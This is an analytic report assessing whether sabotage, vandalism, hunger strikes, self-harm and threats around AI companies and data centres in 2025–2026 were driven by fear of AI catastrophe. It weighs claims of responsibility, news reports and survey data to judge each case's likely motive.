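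An AI-risk motive is slightly less likely when an attacker leaves no explanation. Someone who wants to warn the world about extinction, or to inspire others to act, gains very little from an attack that nobody connects with the cause. The writer of the document in the Altman case put a name on it and tried to explain. Someone who wants to frighten one council, however, can remain anonymous because the councillors will understand the message anyway. The lack of an explanation is not conclusive, since an attacker may plan to explain later and lose the nerve, or may hope only to delay a project without being caught.

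A suspect's silence after an arrest reveals little about motive. Defence lawyers routinely advise clients not to talk, whatever their motive, and investigators can search a known suspect's phone and writings without the suspect's help. Cases with a silent defendant should therefore not be grouped with unsolved cases as "motive unknown". A trial may be enough to establish the defendant's motive, whereas the motive in an unsolved case may never be known.

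Because so few attacks are on record, leaving out every doubtful case has a large effect on the estimated rate. If only the firebombing is counted, the 95% interval for the yearly rate begins at about one attack in 140 years. If the Indianapolis gunman also turned out to fear extinction, there would be two attacks, and the interval would run from about one in 14 years to two a year. A single arrest could therefore raise the lower end almost tenfold. The evidence strongly suggests the gunman did not fear extinction, so the lower count is the better estimate, but a careful dataset would list the shooting separately until police find out who fired.

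## Sabotage of data centres and laboratories

Nobody appears to have sabotaged computing infrastructure mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe, although police have not identified the people behind several of the attacks. Groups that have damaged offices, building sites and power cables since 2025 have often left leaflets, press statements and long letters, mostly about climate change, capitalism, war and surveillance. Their motives are therefore better documented than those of the Indianapolis gunman, who left a three-word note.

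### The Mila institute in Montreal

Shortly before midnight on 15 September 2026, police on patrol in Montreal found smashed windows and graffiti at an office of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. They believed that about 10 people had taken part, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. Vandals also hit a nearby building belonging to an AI company, which Wilkins (2026) did not name in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. Police did not say that anyone had gone inside or touched a computer, so "ransack" is too strong a word for what they described.

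Officers arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene. Wilkins, citing the broadcaster CBC, wrote that they questioned her and released her without conditions. Narcity's *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) mentioned no charges, and police named no group.

One of the slogans on the walls was "burn the data centers". The slogan alone doesn't reveal the painters' motive, and people with very different grievances chanted almost the same words in Montreal the next day, outside All In, a large AI summit that Mila had helped to organise. Maari (2026), in *On vit dans une dystopie*, interviewed a woman from Sherbrooke who objected to the noise, water use and power use of a planned data centre, and to the role of such sites in surveillance and military targeting. A PauseAI member at the protest said that recent warnings from whistleblowers worried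 him.

The organisers' call to join the protest, published as *all out against all* on the website of the activist group PASC, is a better guide to their views. In it, they complained of ecological destruction, alienation, surveillance, war and capitalist power, and did not mention human extinction. They also encouraged readers to put up graffiti and "act directly on the technologies of control and misery in our lives". The people who attacked Mila may well have read the call, but nobody has shown a link.

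The summit is the simplest explanation for the choice of target, since it opened a few hours after the attack. Fear of extinction explains it less well, because Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists who warn that AI could cause human extinction, and he was due to speak at the summit that week. Someone who shared his fear would have had more obvious targets, though a group hostile to every AI laboratory might not have distinguished between them.

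Wilkins and Maari both described growing fear of an AI apocalypse as context for the vandalism. Maari mentioned Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning was in the news, so it could have influenced the vandals, but neither reporter had evidence that it did.

About seven weeks before the attack on Mila, somebody smashed the front windows of a self-serve bakery in Montreal and wrote "Action anti tech" on the wall, according to CP24's *Montreal self-serve bakery vandalized again, perpetrators leave anti-tech message* (2026). The bakery has nothing to do with superintelligence, but its self-service might offend someone who hates automation. If the same people attacked both places, general hostility to technology would explain the attack on Mila much better than fear of advanced AI would. The only evidence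 that they did is that both attacks took place in Montreal and involved broken windows, which is a common form of vandalism.

### The Microsoft site in Amsterdam

On 6 November 2026 protesters breached the fence of a construction site in Sloterdijk, Amsterdam, where Pure Data Centres is building three towers for Microsoft. The project will cost more than $1 billion, according to Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026). The protesters climbed a crane and hung up a banner against data centres and AI. They also sprayed slogans on the concrete foundations, according to Metro's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). Police alleged other damage but did not describe it, and said that some of the people they arrested had objects probably stolen from the site, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum*. One officer had minor injuries.

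Police arrested 218 people for trespass, after first estimating between 150 and 200. By the next day they had released everyone, including one person who had spent the night in a cell, and the data centre was filing a criminal complaint of trespass, damage and burglary, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij*. The afternoon's protest in Amsterdam led to almost six times as many arrests as Wilkins had counted at data-centre protests across the United States in the first seven months of 2026, so it would heavily affect any international tally of "anti-AI arrests".

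Two groups with different plans had come to Sloterdijk, and news reports did not always separate their motives. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* summarised the protest as one against fossil-fuel generators that power data centres. That was the concern of Fossielvrij, a climate group that had planned a peaceful demonstration. Fossielvrij also wanted to press "the pause button" on data centres so that people could decide democratically how to use AI. Its reasons were gas prices, the housing shortage and an overcrowded power grid, although the phrase resembles PauseAI's language.

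The people who broke in belonged to Geef Tegengas ("Push Back"), which blockades infrastructure to oppose fossil fuels, capitalism, military expansion and large technology projects, according to European Pravda's *У Нідерландах поліція затримала до 200 осіб під час акції протесту* (2026). In a statement published in Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*, the group said it acted because Microsoft and other big technology companies contribute to fascism, climate destruction and genocide. It also complained that the towers would take space and grid connections from new homes and use as much electricity as all the households in Amsterdam. Africanews noted that nobody had independently confirmed the electricity figure.

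The group's past actions fit this statement. In August 2025 its members blockaded another Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands because the Israeli military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls there, as Common Dreams' *Protesters Target Dutch Microsoft Data Center for 'Genocidal Collaboration' With IDF* (2025) reported. They demanded that Microsoft delete the data, which would do little to address a fear that the computers themselves might kill everyone.

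Sam van der Beek, a protester in Sloterdijk, said that data centres "will destroy our world", according to Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam*, which relayed an interview from the Guardian. He meant that data centres consume so many resources that they make the planet uninhabitable, and was not warning about superintelligence. His other two reasons for protesting were Amsterdam's water and electricity supply and Microsoft's work for the Israeli army and US immigration police.

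It is also doubtful whether this was sabotage. People usually breach a fence to get in, not to delay construction, and slogans on concrete don't delay it. Geef Tegengas said its action had brought building to a halt, but Metro reported that no work was planned there that day. "Sabotage" would fit better if the unspecified damage included building equipment. The towers were unfinished, so there were probably no AI chips to damage. The action would probably not count under the main Manifold question about attacks on data centres to oppose AI, whose rules exclude damage from a protest.

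Stop Dirty Data Centers, a coalition that includes branches of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, said it had neither instigated nor promoted direct action in Amsterdam. More than 100 groups took part in its protests across Europe, most of which were small and peaceful.

Translation can also introduce errors into the record. Tom's Hardware, which used machine translation, reported that police had arrested the protesters for "domestic violence", but the Dutch offence was *huisvredebreuk*, or trespass.

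### The Berlin blackouts

Attacks on Berlin's electricity grid have harmed far more people. On 3 January 2026 arsonists destroyed cables connected to the Lichterfelde power station in the south-west of the city, cutting off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. The grid operator reconnected some 10,000 households within a day, but most of the others had no power until 7 January. The blackout happened in freezing weather and affected several care homes, Cumhuriyet's *Berlin'de kundaklama alarmı* reported.

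The Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility. People using this name have claimed arson attacks in and around Berlin since 2011. It is less certain whether they were involved in an earlier attack in the south-east of the city, which cut off power to 50,000 people or customers (reports don't make clear which) for up to 60 hours in September 2025. Mondo's *Više od 50.000 domaćinstava ostalo bez struje* listed it among incidents connected with the group, but TAG24's *Bekennerschreiben zu Stromausfall "authentisch"* reported in January that it was still unclear whether the group was responsible.

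In the January letter, the group said it was attacking the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" digital technologies, including AI. It urged others to sabotage data centres and the chip industry, two items on a list of about a dozen that also included air travel, yachts and golf courses.

The group's complaint about AI is almost the opposite of a fear of losing control of it. In the letter, AI is dangerous because it does what its owners want, which is to consume energy, make cities more attractive to investors and help the authorities watch people. The writers mentioned extinction, but they meant the extinction of species through environmental damage, so a search for that word in claims of responsibility would produce a false match.

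The group's history is stronger evidence of its motives than the wording. It claimed to have destroyed a high-voltage cable in Berlin in 2018 and to have burned power cables at the construction site of Tesla's factory near the city in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. In March 2024 it sabotaged an electricity pylon, which stopped production at the same factory. Since it had chosen similar targets for years without giving AI as a main reason, it would probably have attacked the grid in January 2026 even if nobody had been building AI data centres. Germany's domestic intelligence service links the group to "Switch off", a far-left campaign that promotes sabotage of energy infrastructure because of the climate crisis.

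Power for AI counts as compute, so an attack on the grid could in principle be sabotage of compute. This attack mainly affected households, shops and care homes. Computer Weekly did not report any data centre losing power.

Three later attacks show how risky it is to infer a culprit from the type of target. In June 2026 arsonists blacked out Reutlingen, in south-western Germany, by setting fire to a substation, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (2026) compared the attack with recent ones in Berlin. On 1 September attackers struck two power stations in different parts of the country in apparently the same way. Eikmanns's *Vulkangruppe oder staatliche Auftraggeber* (2026) concluded from this pattern that a foreign state was a likelier culprit than the Volcano Group. On 5 October a blackout hit Marzahn, in eastern Berlin, and an unknown group called Kinder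 des Zorns ("Children of Wrath") claimed it in an anti-capitalist letter, according to Steinmüller's *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (2026). Electricity is a target for climate militants, anarchists and hostile governments, and could be one for people who fear advanced AI.

### A networking event and driverless cars

On 14 August 2025, six masked people attacked a shared office building in Portland, Oregon, while AI professionals were holding a networking event there. They threw paint at the building and damaged 14 parked cars, according to Willamette Week's *Coworking Office Kiln's Southeast Portland Building and Parking Lot Vandalized* (2025). Nobody was hurt. Leaflets left at the scene announced a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", named after a war between humans and thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

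The text is about class and screens, although its name suggests a fear that machines will take over. Its writers contrasted "techies" drinking cocktails with people "at the bottom of the social order", and urged readers to smash the screens that were "brainwashing" them. They may have chosen the name only because it refers to the most famous fictional revolt against machines.

Attacks on driverless cars provide even less evidence of fear of advanced AI. By the end of 2018, police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded at least 21 attacks on test vehicles belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company. One man who pointed a gun at a car told officers that he hated the vehicles because a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian nearby. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo taxi, and in June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during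 protests against immigration raids. These incidents seem to have arisen from fear of road deaths, crowd disorder and anger at the authorities. Destroying a taxi also would not slow the training of a more powerful AI model, so someone who feared superintelligence would have little reason to do it except as a symbolic act.

### Letters claiming responsibility

A letter that is good evidence of who carried out an attack can still be poor evidence of their motive. According to Mondo, German investigators believed the Volcano Group's letter because it contained details of the fire that they already knew. Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, called it authentic.

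Such details can be strong evidence that a letter came from the attackers. Suppose that only one in ten letters claiming an attack is genuine, that 80% of genuine letters contain an accurate unpublished detail, and that 2% of hoax letters contain one by luck. A letter with one such detail would then have about an 82% chance of being genuine, and a letter with two independent details would have a chance of more than 99%. These details don't help establish motive, because real attackers know them whether or not they are honest about their reasons.

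Because the letter is anonymous, investigators cannot compare it with the writer's private messages or earlier life, the kind of evidence that makes the document in the Altman case so informative. When Computer Weekly reported on the January attack, police had never identified or arrested anyone for an attack by the Volcano Group. The group's size is unknown, and the person who writes the letter and the person who lights the fire may be different people with different motives.

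An anonymous group also cannot control who uses its name. After the January attack, people who said they were the original Volcano Group of 2011 published their own statement. Several groups with little in common may therefore have used the name, in which case the attacks since 2018 would be weaker evidence of what the arsonists of 2026 wanted.

**A text that lists several causes** lets readers choose the one that interests them. Computer Weekly, a technology magazine, put AI in its headline about the Berlin attack, while Mondo summarised the attackers' letter as a statement against fossil fuels and did not mention AI. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Montréal Attack* describes the same problem in a case that was not about AI, in which a man killed two people in a July 2026 attack on an adult entertainment and technology company. The firm's analyst argued that any manifesto is "usually a grab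 bag of grievances", and that commentators had played down the attacker's misogyny in favour of other themes.

Attackers who list many causes may still have a main one. They may add popular grievances to attract allies, or leave out an unpopular one. The best way to find the Volcano Group's main cause is to see which one stays constant across its attacks, and that is opposition to fossil fuels and the industries that use them. The group seems to have added AI later.

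False claims of responsibility are easy to make. A group can take credit for somebody else's attack or an accidental fire, and a state can attribute its own attack to an invented radical group. A genuine attacker can also misdescribe the attack. The Volcano Group wrote that its aim had not been to cause a blackout, but a police spokesman said it had also boasted of cutting off the ruling class's electricity, according to Cumhuriyet. In a second statement, published on 8 January, the group regretted the effect on ordinary residents and said it would have chosen a warmer time of year had it known the consequences. The motive given in a letter written after an attack may be partly an attempt to justify the results.

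Reporting errors make this worse. TAG24 reported that the January letter named a technology park in Adlershof as a target. But Adlershof is in south-east Berlin, where the September 2025 blackout took place, and the January attack was in the south-west. The reporter may have confused the letters about the two attacks.

### Sabotage to prevent an AI catastrophe

No confirmed sabotage of compute is known to have had an AI-risk motive. The known cases fall short for different reasons.

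| Attack | Damage to compute | Best-supported motive | Evidence of fear of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila, Montreal | None reported | Unknown, but probably hostility to the summit and the AI industry | None |
| Microsoft site, Amsterdam | Some damage at an unfinished data centre | Opposition to big tech, war and climate damage | None |
| Berlin power cables, January 2026 | Damage to the grid, with no AI site reported to have lost power | Opposition to fossil fuels and capitalism | None |
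| Networking event, Portland | None | Class resentment and hostility to technology | Only the name on the leaflets |
| OpenAI's headquarters, April 2026 | None, since the target was an office | Fear of extinction, if the allegations are true | Strong |

The attack on OpenAI's headquarters is the closest case in motive to sabotage driven by fear of AI. The military strikes on computing sites in Sasovo and Tehran caused the most comparable damage, but both were part of wars.

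Records based on claims of responsibility and news reports could miss some sabotage. Someone who wanted only to delay an AI model they considered dangerous would have little reason to announce what they had done, and might prefer the damage to look like an accident. A company that discovered sabotage by an employee might also keep it quiet to protect its share price or its security. But leading companies typically train their models at several sites, so a saboteur would have to do a great deal of damage to delay one, and large unexplained losses would attract insurers and investigators. Sabotage that delayed the most advanced AI for months would therefore probably have been noticed, though small acts could easily have been missed.

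## Hunger strikes, self-harm and despair over AI

Hunger strikers usually announce who they are and what they want, so their motives are far easier to establish than those of arsonists who sign a letter with an invented name. At least five people have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies since September 2025. Four of them have said publicly that advanced AI could kill everyone. News reports mention no deaths among them.

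### Why self-harm counts as an extreme act

The category of extreme acts includes serious self-harm so that it covers a death on hunger strike, which terrorism records would leave out. Criminal law mostly deals with harm to others. Suicide has not been a crime in England and Wales since 1961, although encouraging or assisting it still is, and a competent adult who is not in custody may generally refuse food. Police could arrest a hunger striker at an AI company's door for trespass or obstruction, but not for refusing to eat. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Tibetan Protester Dies* reported in July 2026 that China has made it a crime to self-immolate, or to assist or even witness self-immolation.

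The main ethical difference between a hunger strike and an attack on others is consent. A hunger striker chooses to risk his or her own health, whereas whoever threw the firebomb at Altman's gate endangered other people. Consent does not remove every ethical concern, because relatives also suffer, other people may copy the act, and the striker is trying to make a company choose between giving in and being blamed for an injury. Severe mental illness can also cast doubt on whether the choice was free.

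### The hunger strikes

Three men went on hunger strike in September 2025, and at least two more people began one in November 2026. The table leaves out the second person in the 2026 strike, about whom the reports give almost no details.

| Striker | Place | Length | Main demand | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 30 days from 1 September 2025 | Stop developing dangerous AI and help to halt the global race | He stopped, with no public response from the company |
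| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | About a week from 5 September 2025 | A public promise to halt if all the other major companies did | He stopped on the advice of two doctors |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | At least six days from 7 September 2025 | Joined Trazzi's protest | It ended before Reichstadter's did |
| Elliot Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco | At least five days from about 23 November 2026 | Stop recursive self-improvement | Unclear |

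Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder, gave a security guard a letter asking for a meeting with Dario Amodei and said he would continue his hunger strike until Amodei agreed. He also wanted Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded to the protests. When Reichstadter gave up the strike, he blamed "the corrupt and inept governments of this world" for protecting the companies.

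His motives were slightly mixed. In his opening statement, reposted as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he first complained that AI was already seriously harming society, then warned that it could destroy life on Earth. But in interviews he talked mostly about the danger to his own life, his children's lives and everyone else's, so fear of catastrophe was very probably his main reason.

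That fear doesn't explain why he chose a hunger strike, a method he had already used for another cause. In April 2022 he went without food for two weeks to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, and two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with him one Friday, told the Standard that she might begin her own strike. She mentioned jobs, data privacy and the environmental harm from data centres. A strike for those reasons would not have had an AI-risk motive, even if she held it at the same door and in support of him.

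Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who now makes films, asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies in the West and China did the same. Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, quoted Trazzi as wanting something that Hassabis might agree to "in the next couple of weeks". Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis passed the letter on. Critics replied that such a promise would change little, because the other companies would never all stop unless governments made them.

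The hunger strikers had little medical supervision. Trazzi wrote during the strike that he was watching his health and that medics near the site were willing to help. He stopped after a fainting episode. The Standard mentioned no doctor overseeing Reichstadter, who coached Sheremet over a video call on how to look after himself. Another hunger striker's advice is a poor substitute for a doctor's, because both strikers want the protest to continue.

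### The strike of November 2026

Callender's strike began days after Anthropic's shares started trading. The demands went well beyond a halt to recursive self-improvement. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop training AI altogether, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a message titled "AI might kill everyone" on its products. Anthropic did not immediately reply to Davis's request for comment.

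TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that Callender published eight conditions and promised to end the hunger strike if any one of them was met. Callender would also stop if health measurements passed limits set in advance, or if other work became a better use of the time, neither of which depended on Anthropic. These are sensible precautions, but a person's judgement may get worse as a fast goes on, and it is unclear whether anyone else had the power to enforce the limits.

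The conditions also suggest that Callender expected to survive, since they allowed for an end to the strike. Callender told reporters that a strike of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic", according to Tom's Hardware. Callender also planned to protest at OpenAI afterwards. Whatever one thinks of the risk, these statements and plans suggest that Callender wanted publicity for a campaign.

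Several people sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving Day, but skipping one meal in solidarity is not a hunger strike. If Callender continued the hunger strike, 5 December was its 13th day.

### Protest or self-harm?

Whether any of these strikes counts as an extreme act depends on whether the definition is based on injury or risk. None of the strikers has reported a lasting injury. A definition based on risk would need a minimum length of fast, but length alone is a poor guide to danger. Fox's *Palestine Action-linked protesters end their weeks-long UK hunger strike* reported in January 2026 that two prisoners in Britain had refused food for 66 and 73 days. A third prisoner, who had a muscle disease and was on a stricter fast, needed hospital treatment after 17 days, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike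 in UK*.

A better rule would count a hunger strike when it causes serious injury, or when the striker continues after a doctor has warned of it. Trazzi's strike clearly would not count, because he stopped when doctors told him to. The fairest label for Reichstadter's strike in a dataset would be "borderline", because thirty days is dangerous but there is no public medical evidence about his condition.

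The prisoners were also protesting against an institution that was responsible for them, had medical staff and could change the conditions they complained about. Anthropic has no such duty to a protester outside its offices, and it cannot end the global AI race on its own.

Some people who share the strikers' worry thought the protest was a mistake. One commenter on the post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, argued that a hunger strike can work by attracting attention or by forcing someone to act. The commenter thought Reichstadter's would do neither and was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter also feared that others would copy him for the same attention, and asked the moderators to act on the post. Another reader, though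 very uncertain about hunger strikes, replied that the forum's members were too quick to dismiss such tactics.

"Delusional" is too strong, since Nobel laureates have warned of the same danger and Reichstadter's plan had a recognisable purpose. The worry about imitation is better supported. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi wrote that he was there to support Reichstadter, and he later said he probably wouldn't have been there without Reichstadter's example. Sheremet then travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. Within a week, three men were on hunger strike, although Trazzi and Sheremet fasted for less time than Reichstadter.

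Six months later Trazzi helped organise a lawful march in San Francisco, and Reichstadter took part, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Neither man is accused of violence, and Reichstadter's later arrest was for a peaceful blockade.

Few others have gone as far. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between the urgency campaigners express and their openness to drastic measures. PauseAI gained 681 volunteers in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. That is more than 100 times the number of known hunger strikers over 15 months.

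### Deaths attributed to fear of AI

A limited search in December 2026 found no documented suicide or self-immolation that had been reliably attributed to fear of advanced AI. It consisted of two searches of English-language news, one for suicides and one for self-immolations, and could easily have missed local reports, coroners' records and cases in other languages. Anyone who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain or Ireland, or contact a doctor or local crisis line elsewhere.

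The search for suicides driven by fear of AI mainly found deaths that relatives or reporters had linked to chatbot use. These belong in a separate category, because a person may become dependent on a chatbot, or receive dangerous replies from it, without ever worrying about superintelligence. A headline such as "AI linked to suicide" could describe either kind of death.

Even a suicide note that mentioned AI would be weak evidence by itself that fear of AI contributed to the death. Nearly 50,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reported that 53% of 1,770 American adults surveyed by YouGov for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. If people who die by suicide hold this belief at the same rate, it would be shared by about 26,000 of them a year, even if it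 never contributed to a death. Investigators would therefore need evidence that the belief mattered to the person, such as months of writing about little else, changes in how the person lived because of it, or accounts from friends and doctors.

Motive is also harder to establish for a suicide than for an attack, because there is no defendant to question and usually no trial. A coroner decides how someone died and whether the person intended it, and may have no reason to decide which fear mattered most. Families may keep a note private, and guidelines for journalists advise against publishing one, because prominent or dramatic coverage can lead to further suicides. These are good reasons for silence, but they mean that a death motivated by fear of AI could occur without becoming public, which is much less likely for an attack on a chief executive.

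Public protest deaths leave more evidence, but official findings can still be slow to follow. After a Tibetan man died outside the United Nations in New York in July 2026, police would not comment on his reasons, according to CNN's *Man with Tibetan flag dies* (2026). He had carried a Tibetan flag, and a video posted to the same account as the live stream of his death called for Tibetan independence. Tibetan activist groups described him as a campaigner. Few people would doubt the political motive, but this evidence does not show whether he was ill or what else was happening in his life. One of his friends said he should not have done it.

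The International Campaign for Tibet counts nearly 160 such deaths and injuries among Tibetans since 2009. Imitation could produce a cluster like this, but so could a shared grievance, since the cases began after China suppressed protests across Tibet in 2008. The total alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Several deaths over AI in the same month would be just as hard to interpret, because the later ones might imitate the first or all of them might be reactions to the same alarming news.

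Campaigners and their opponents would both have reasons to misdescribe a death. Supporters might call it a sacrifice, which is inaccurate if the person was in a crisis that treatment could have eased, and dangerous because it encourages others to do the same. Opponents might use the death as proof that warnings about AI are reckless. The person's own earlier writings would be better evidence than either account.

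### Fear, distress and despair

Believing that AI will probably destroy humanity is different from being distressed about it. In the YouGov survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. The sample of 1,770 gives a margin of error of just over two percentage points before accounting for weighting, so it is unclear whether much more than half of the population thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. The survey measured opinions, not how many people lose sleep, see a doctor or change their plans because of AI.

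James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offered one reason why AI alarms people more than older dangers do. He told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and that they neither understand AI nor feel they control it. His explanation covers ordinary anxiety, but it would not explain why a handful of people starve themselves when millions with the same worry do not.

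Writing about gloom over AI can make it look more widespread than the evidence shows. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) uses the term "existential mood" to mean a shared sense of whether humanity can die out and how soon. The title quotes a political scientist's reply when, in about 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Torres asked him how he was. He was talking about the state of the world, so his remark is not evidence of despair caused by AI.

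Despair about AI may also be unrelated to extinction. In Blaze Media's *Is this the number-crunchers' come-to-Jesus moment?* (2026), a mathematician described "a profound spiritual crisis" after AI models solved many long-standing problems in his field. He was grieving for the meaning of his life's work, and said he was not suicidal. Researchers who asked people only whether they felt hopeless about AI would group him with someone who expected to be dead by 2030.

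Protest seems to ease that feeling for some people. A 28-year-old bartender who disrupted a technology dinner in London with the group Pull the Plug told Formosa Deportiva that it was "easy to fall into a spiral that it's too late" and that she wanted to show others they were not powerless. Trazzi, too, wrote during his strike that he didn't feel powerless and found it empowering to say what he thought. Activists have an interest in presenting themselves this way, and people in the deepest despair are unlikely to join a protest or talk to a reporter. None of the hunger strikers described wanting to die, but Trazzi told Waite that protest could take a more drastic turn as people became more desperate, giving the example of young people who could no longer plan a career or a family.

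## Threats, police files and the counting of extremists

Threats over AI are far more common than attacks, and most reported threats concern data centres. A credible threat to kill is a serious crime and therefore an extreme act, so a full record would include some of these threats. Reporters, researchers and police have each collected threats under different rules.

### The CNN count

CNN published an unusually detailed count in October 2026. It drew on more than 100 police reports from the previous year, according to World Journal. Ynet, an Israeli news site that also summarised the investigation, wrote that police in dozens of communities had responded more than 100 times to threats linked to data centres, but by its own breakdown only about 70 cases involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks. Dozens of other reports described street protests, confrontations with data-centre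 crews and requests for extra patrols near officials' homes. The larger figure is a measure of the work the dispute has made for police, which came to hundreds of hours. The figure of 70 is a better measure of threats, though these are still allegations.

In February, while the city of Troy, Illinois, was considering a data centre, a 33-year-old businessman allegedly suggested on Facebook that people start shooting those involved so that nobody would ever build it. Police arrested him the same day, and he faces charges of intimidation and harassment. He says his words were taken out of context. In June, prosecutors in Utah charged someone with stalking and threats of violence over a message about shooting an official in the face. After Westlake, Texas, approved a project, somebody wrote online that it was time to use bullets on council members.

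In Counterman v. Colorado (2023) the US Supreme Court ruled that a threat is punishable only if the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take it as a threat of violence. Urging others to shoot is closer to incitement, which the First Amendment protects unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A caller who told local officials in a voicemail obtained by Scripps News that they deserved an early death was expressing a wish. Some of the 70 cases might therefore end without a conviction even if the police recorded every word correctly.

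Ynet lists bomb threats separately. Building sites in several states received more than ten, and the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has an unusually high concentration of data centres, recorded at least nine in a year. On 22 April a handwritten note at an Amazon site in Manassas, also in northern Virginia, warned that pipe bombs would go off within half an hour. Workers fled, and police searched the site with dogs and found nothing. The same month, thousands of workers left a site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, because of a note, and a second note appeared there a month later. Police have found no suspects, so they cannot tell whether the Loudoun threats came from different angry residents or from one person who had learned that a note would make workers leave.

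Very few of the threats led to violence. The only example in either summary is the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's house, and even that may not have been a threat carried out, since neither summary suggests that the gunman had threatened the councillor beforehand.

Some threats arose from mistakes. Scripps News found that callers from across the country told the leaders of Tyrone Township, Michigan, that they should be gutted and dismembered for selling out to data-centre developers, although the township had no data-centre project and had a moratorium on them. The threats began after a video showed officials refusing to say whether they had signed non-disclosure agreements. In Cathedral City, California, a builder received abusive calls at night because people thought his crew, which was building houses, was working on a data centre.

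It can also be unclear which side of the dispute a threat came from. Ten days after the council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium, police told its members about a credible death threat. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reported that nobody knew whether the sender supported or opposed data centres. The threat could be counted among "threats over data centres", but not yet among threats by AI's opponents.

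In Bell County, Texas, police arrested a man who had replied to a post about local data centres that "we" could always kill them. This is probably the arrest described in KXXV's *More police presence at Temple City Council meetings following death threat*, since Temple is in that county. A group fighting the city's data centres said the threat turned out to be "entirely unrelated to Temple". If the group is right, the threat still belongs in a national total, but it is not evidence about Temple's residents.

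All these numbers are far smaller than the number of people who object to data centres. In a Gallup poll quoted by PJ Media's *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026), an average of seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it. That 48% is roughly 130 million adults, or nearly two million for each of the 70 cases. CNN's reports cover only some communities, and officials surely ignore many threats. But even if there were 100 times as many cases, there would be only one for about every 19,000 strong opponents.

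### Intelligence reports on anti-technology extremism

Intelligence analysts have been writing mainly about violence that has not happened. Daniel Boguslaw's WIRED article *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports that he obtained. They come from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, the US offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence about threats.

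The phrase "anti-tech violent extremist" comes from an assessment by New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. Its analysts wrote that new AI technology may cause chaos in the next five years, and that this could lead to large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity", especially in big cities. The quoted passage is a forecast about technology, public reaction and crime, and it describes no plot. Boguslaw found that the term did not appear in any public report or guide on domestic extremism from the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and that it put a wide range of ideologies into one category.

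As written, the New York category is no wider than the researchers' term "anti-technology extremism", which covers people who think violence against technology is justified. Both require violence or support for it. Boguslaw worries mainly about how agencies apply the label. He told the journalist Chris Hedges that the categories could include anyone from a rowdy student at a protest to a pensioner who goes to a council meeting to oppose a data centre. The documents also list many kinds of suspicious behaviour, some of which peaceful protesters could easily engage in.

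The documents covered in Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* use the same label for the case of Ziz, whose associates are accused of several killings, and for fusion centers' attention to town-hall meetings. None of the alleged reasons for those killings involved AI, so the Zizian case does not support the idea that a meeting about AI infrastructure might turn violent.

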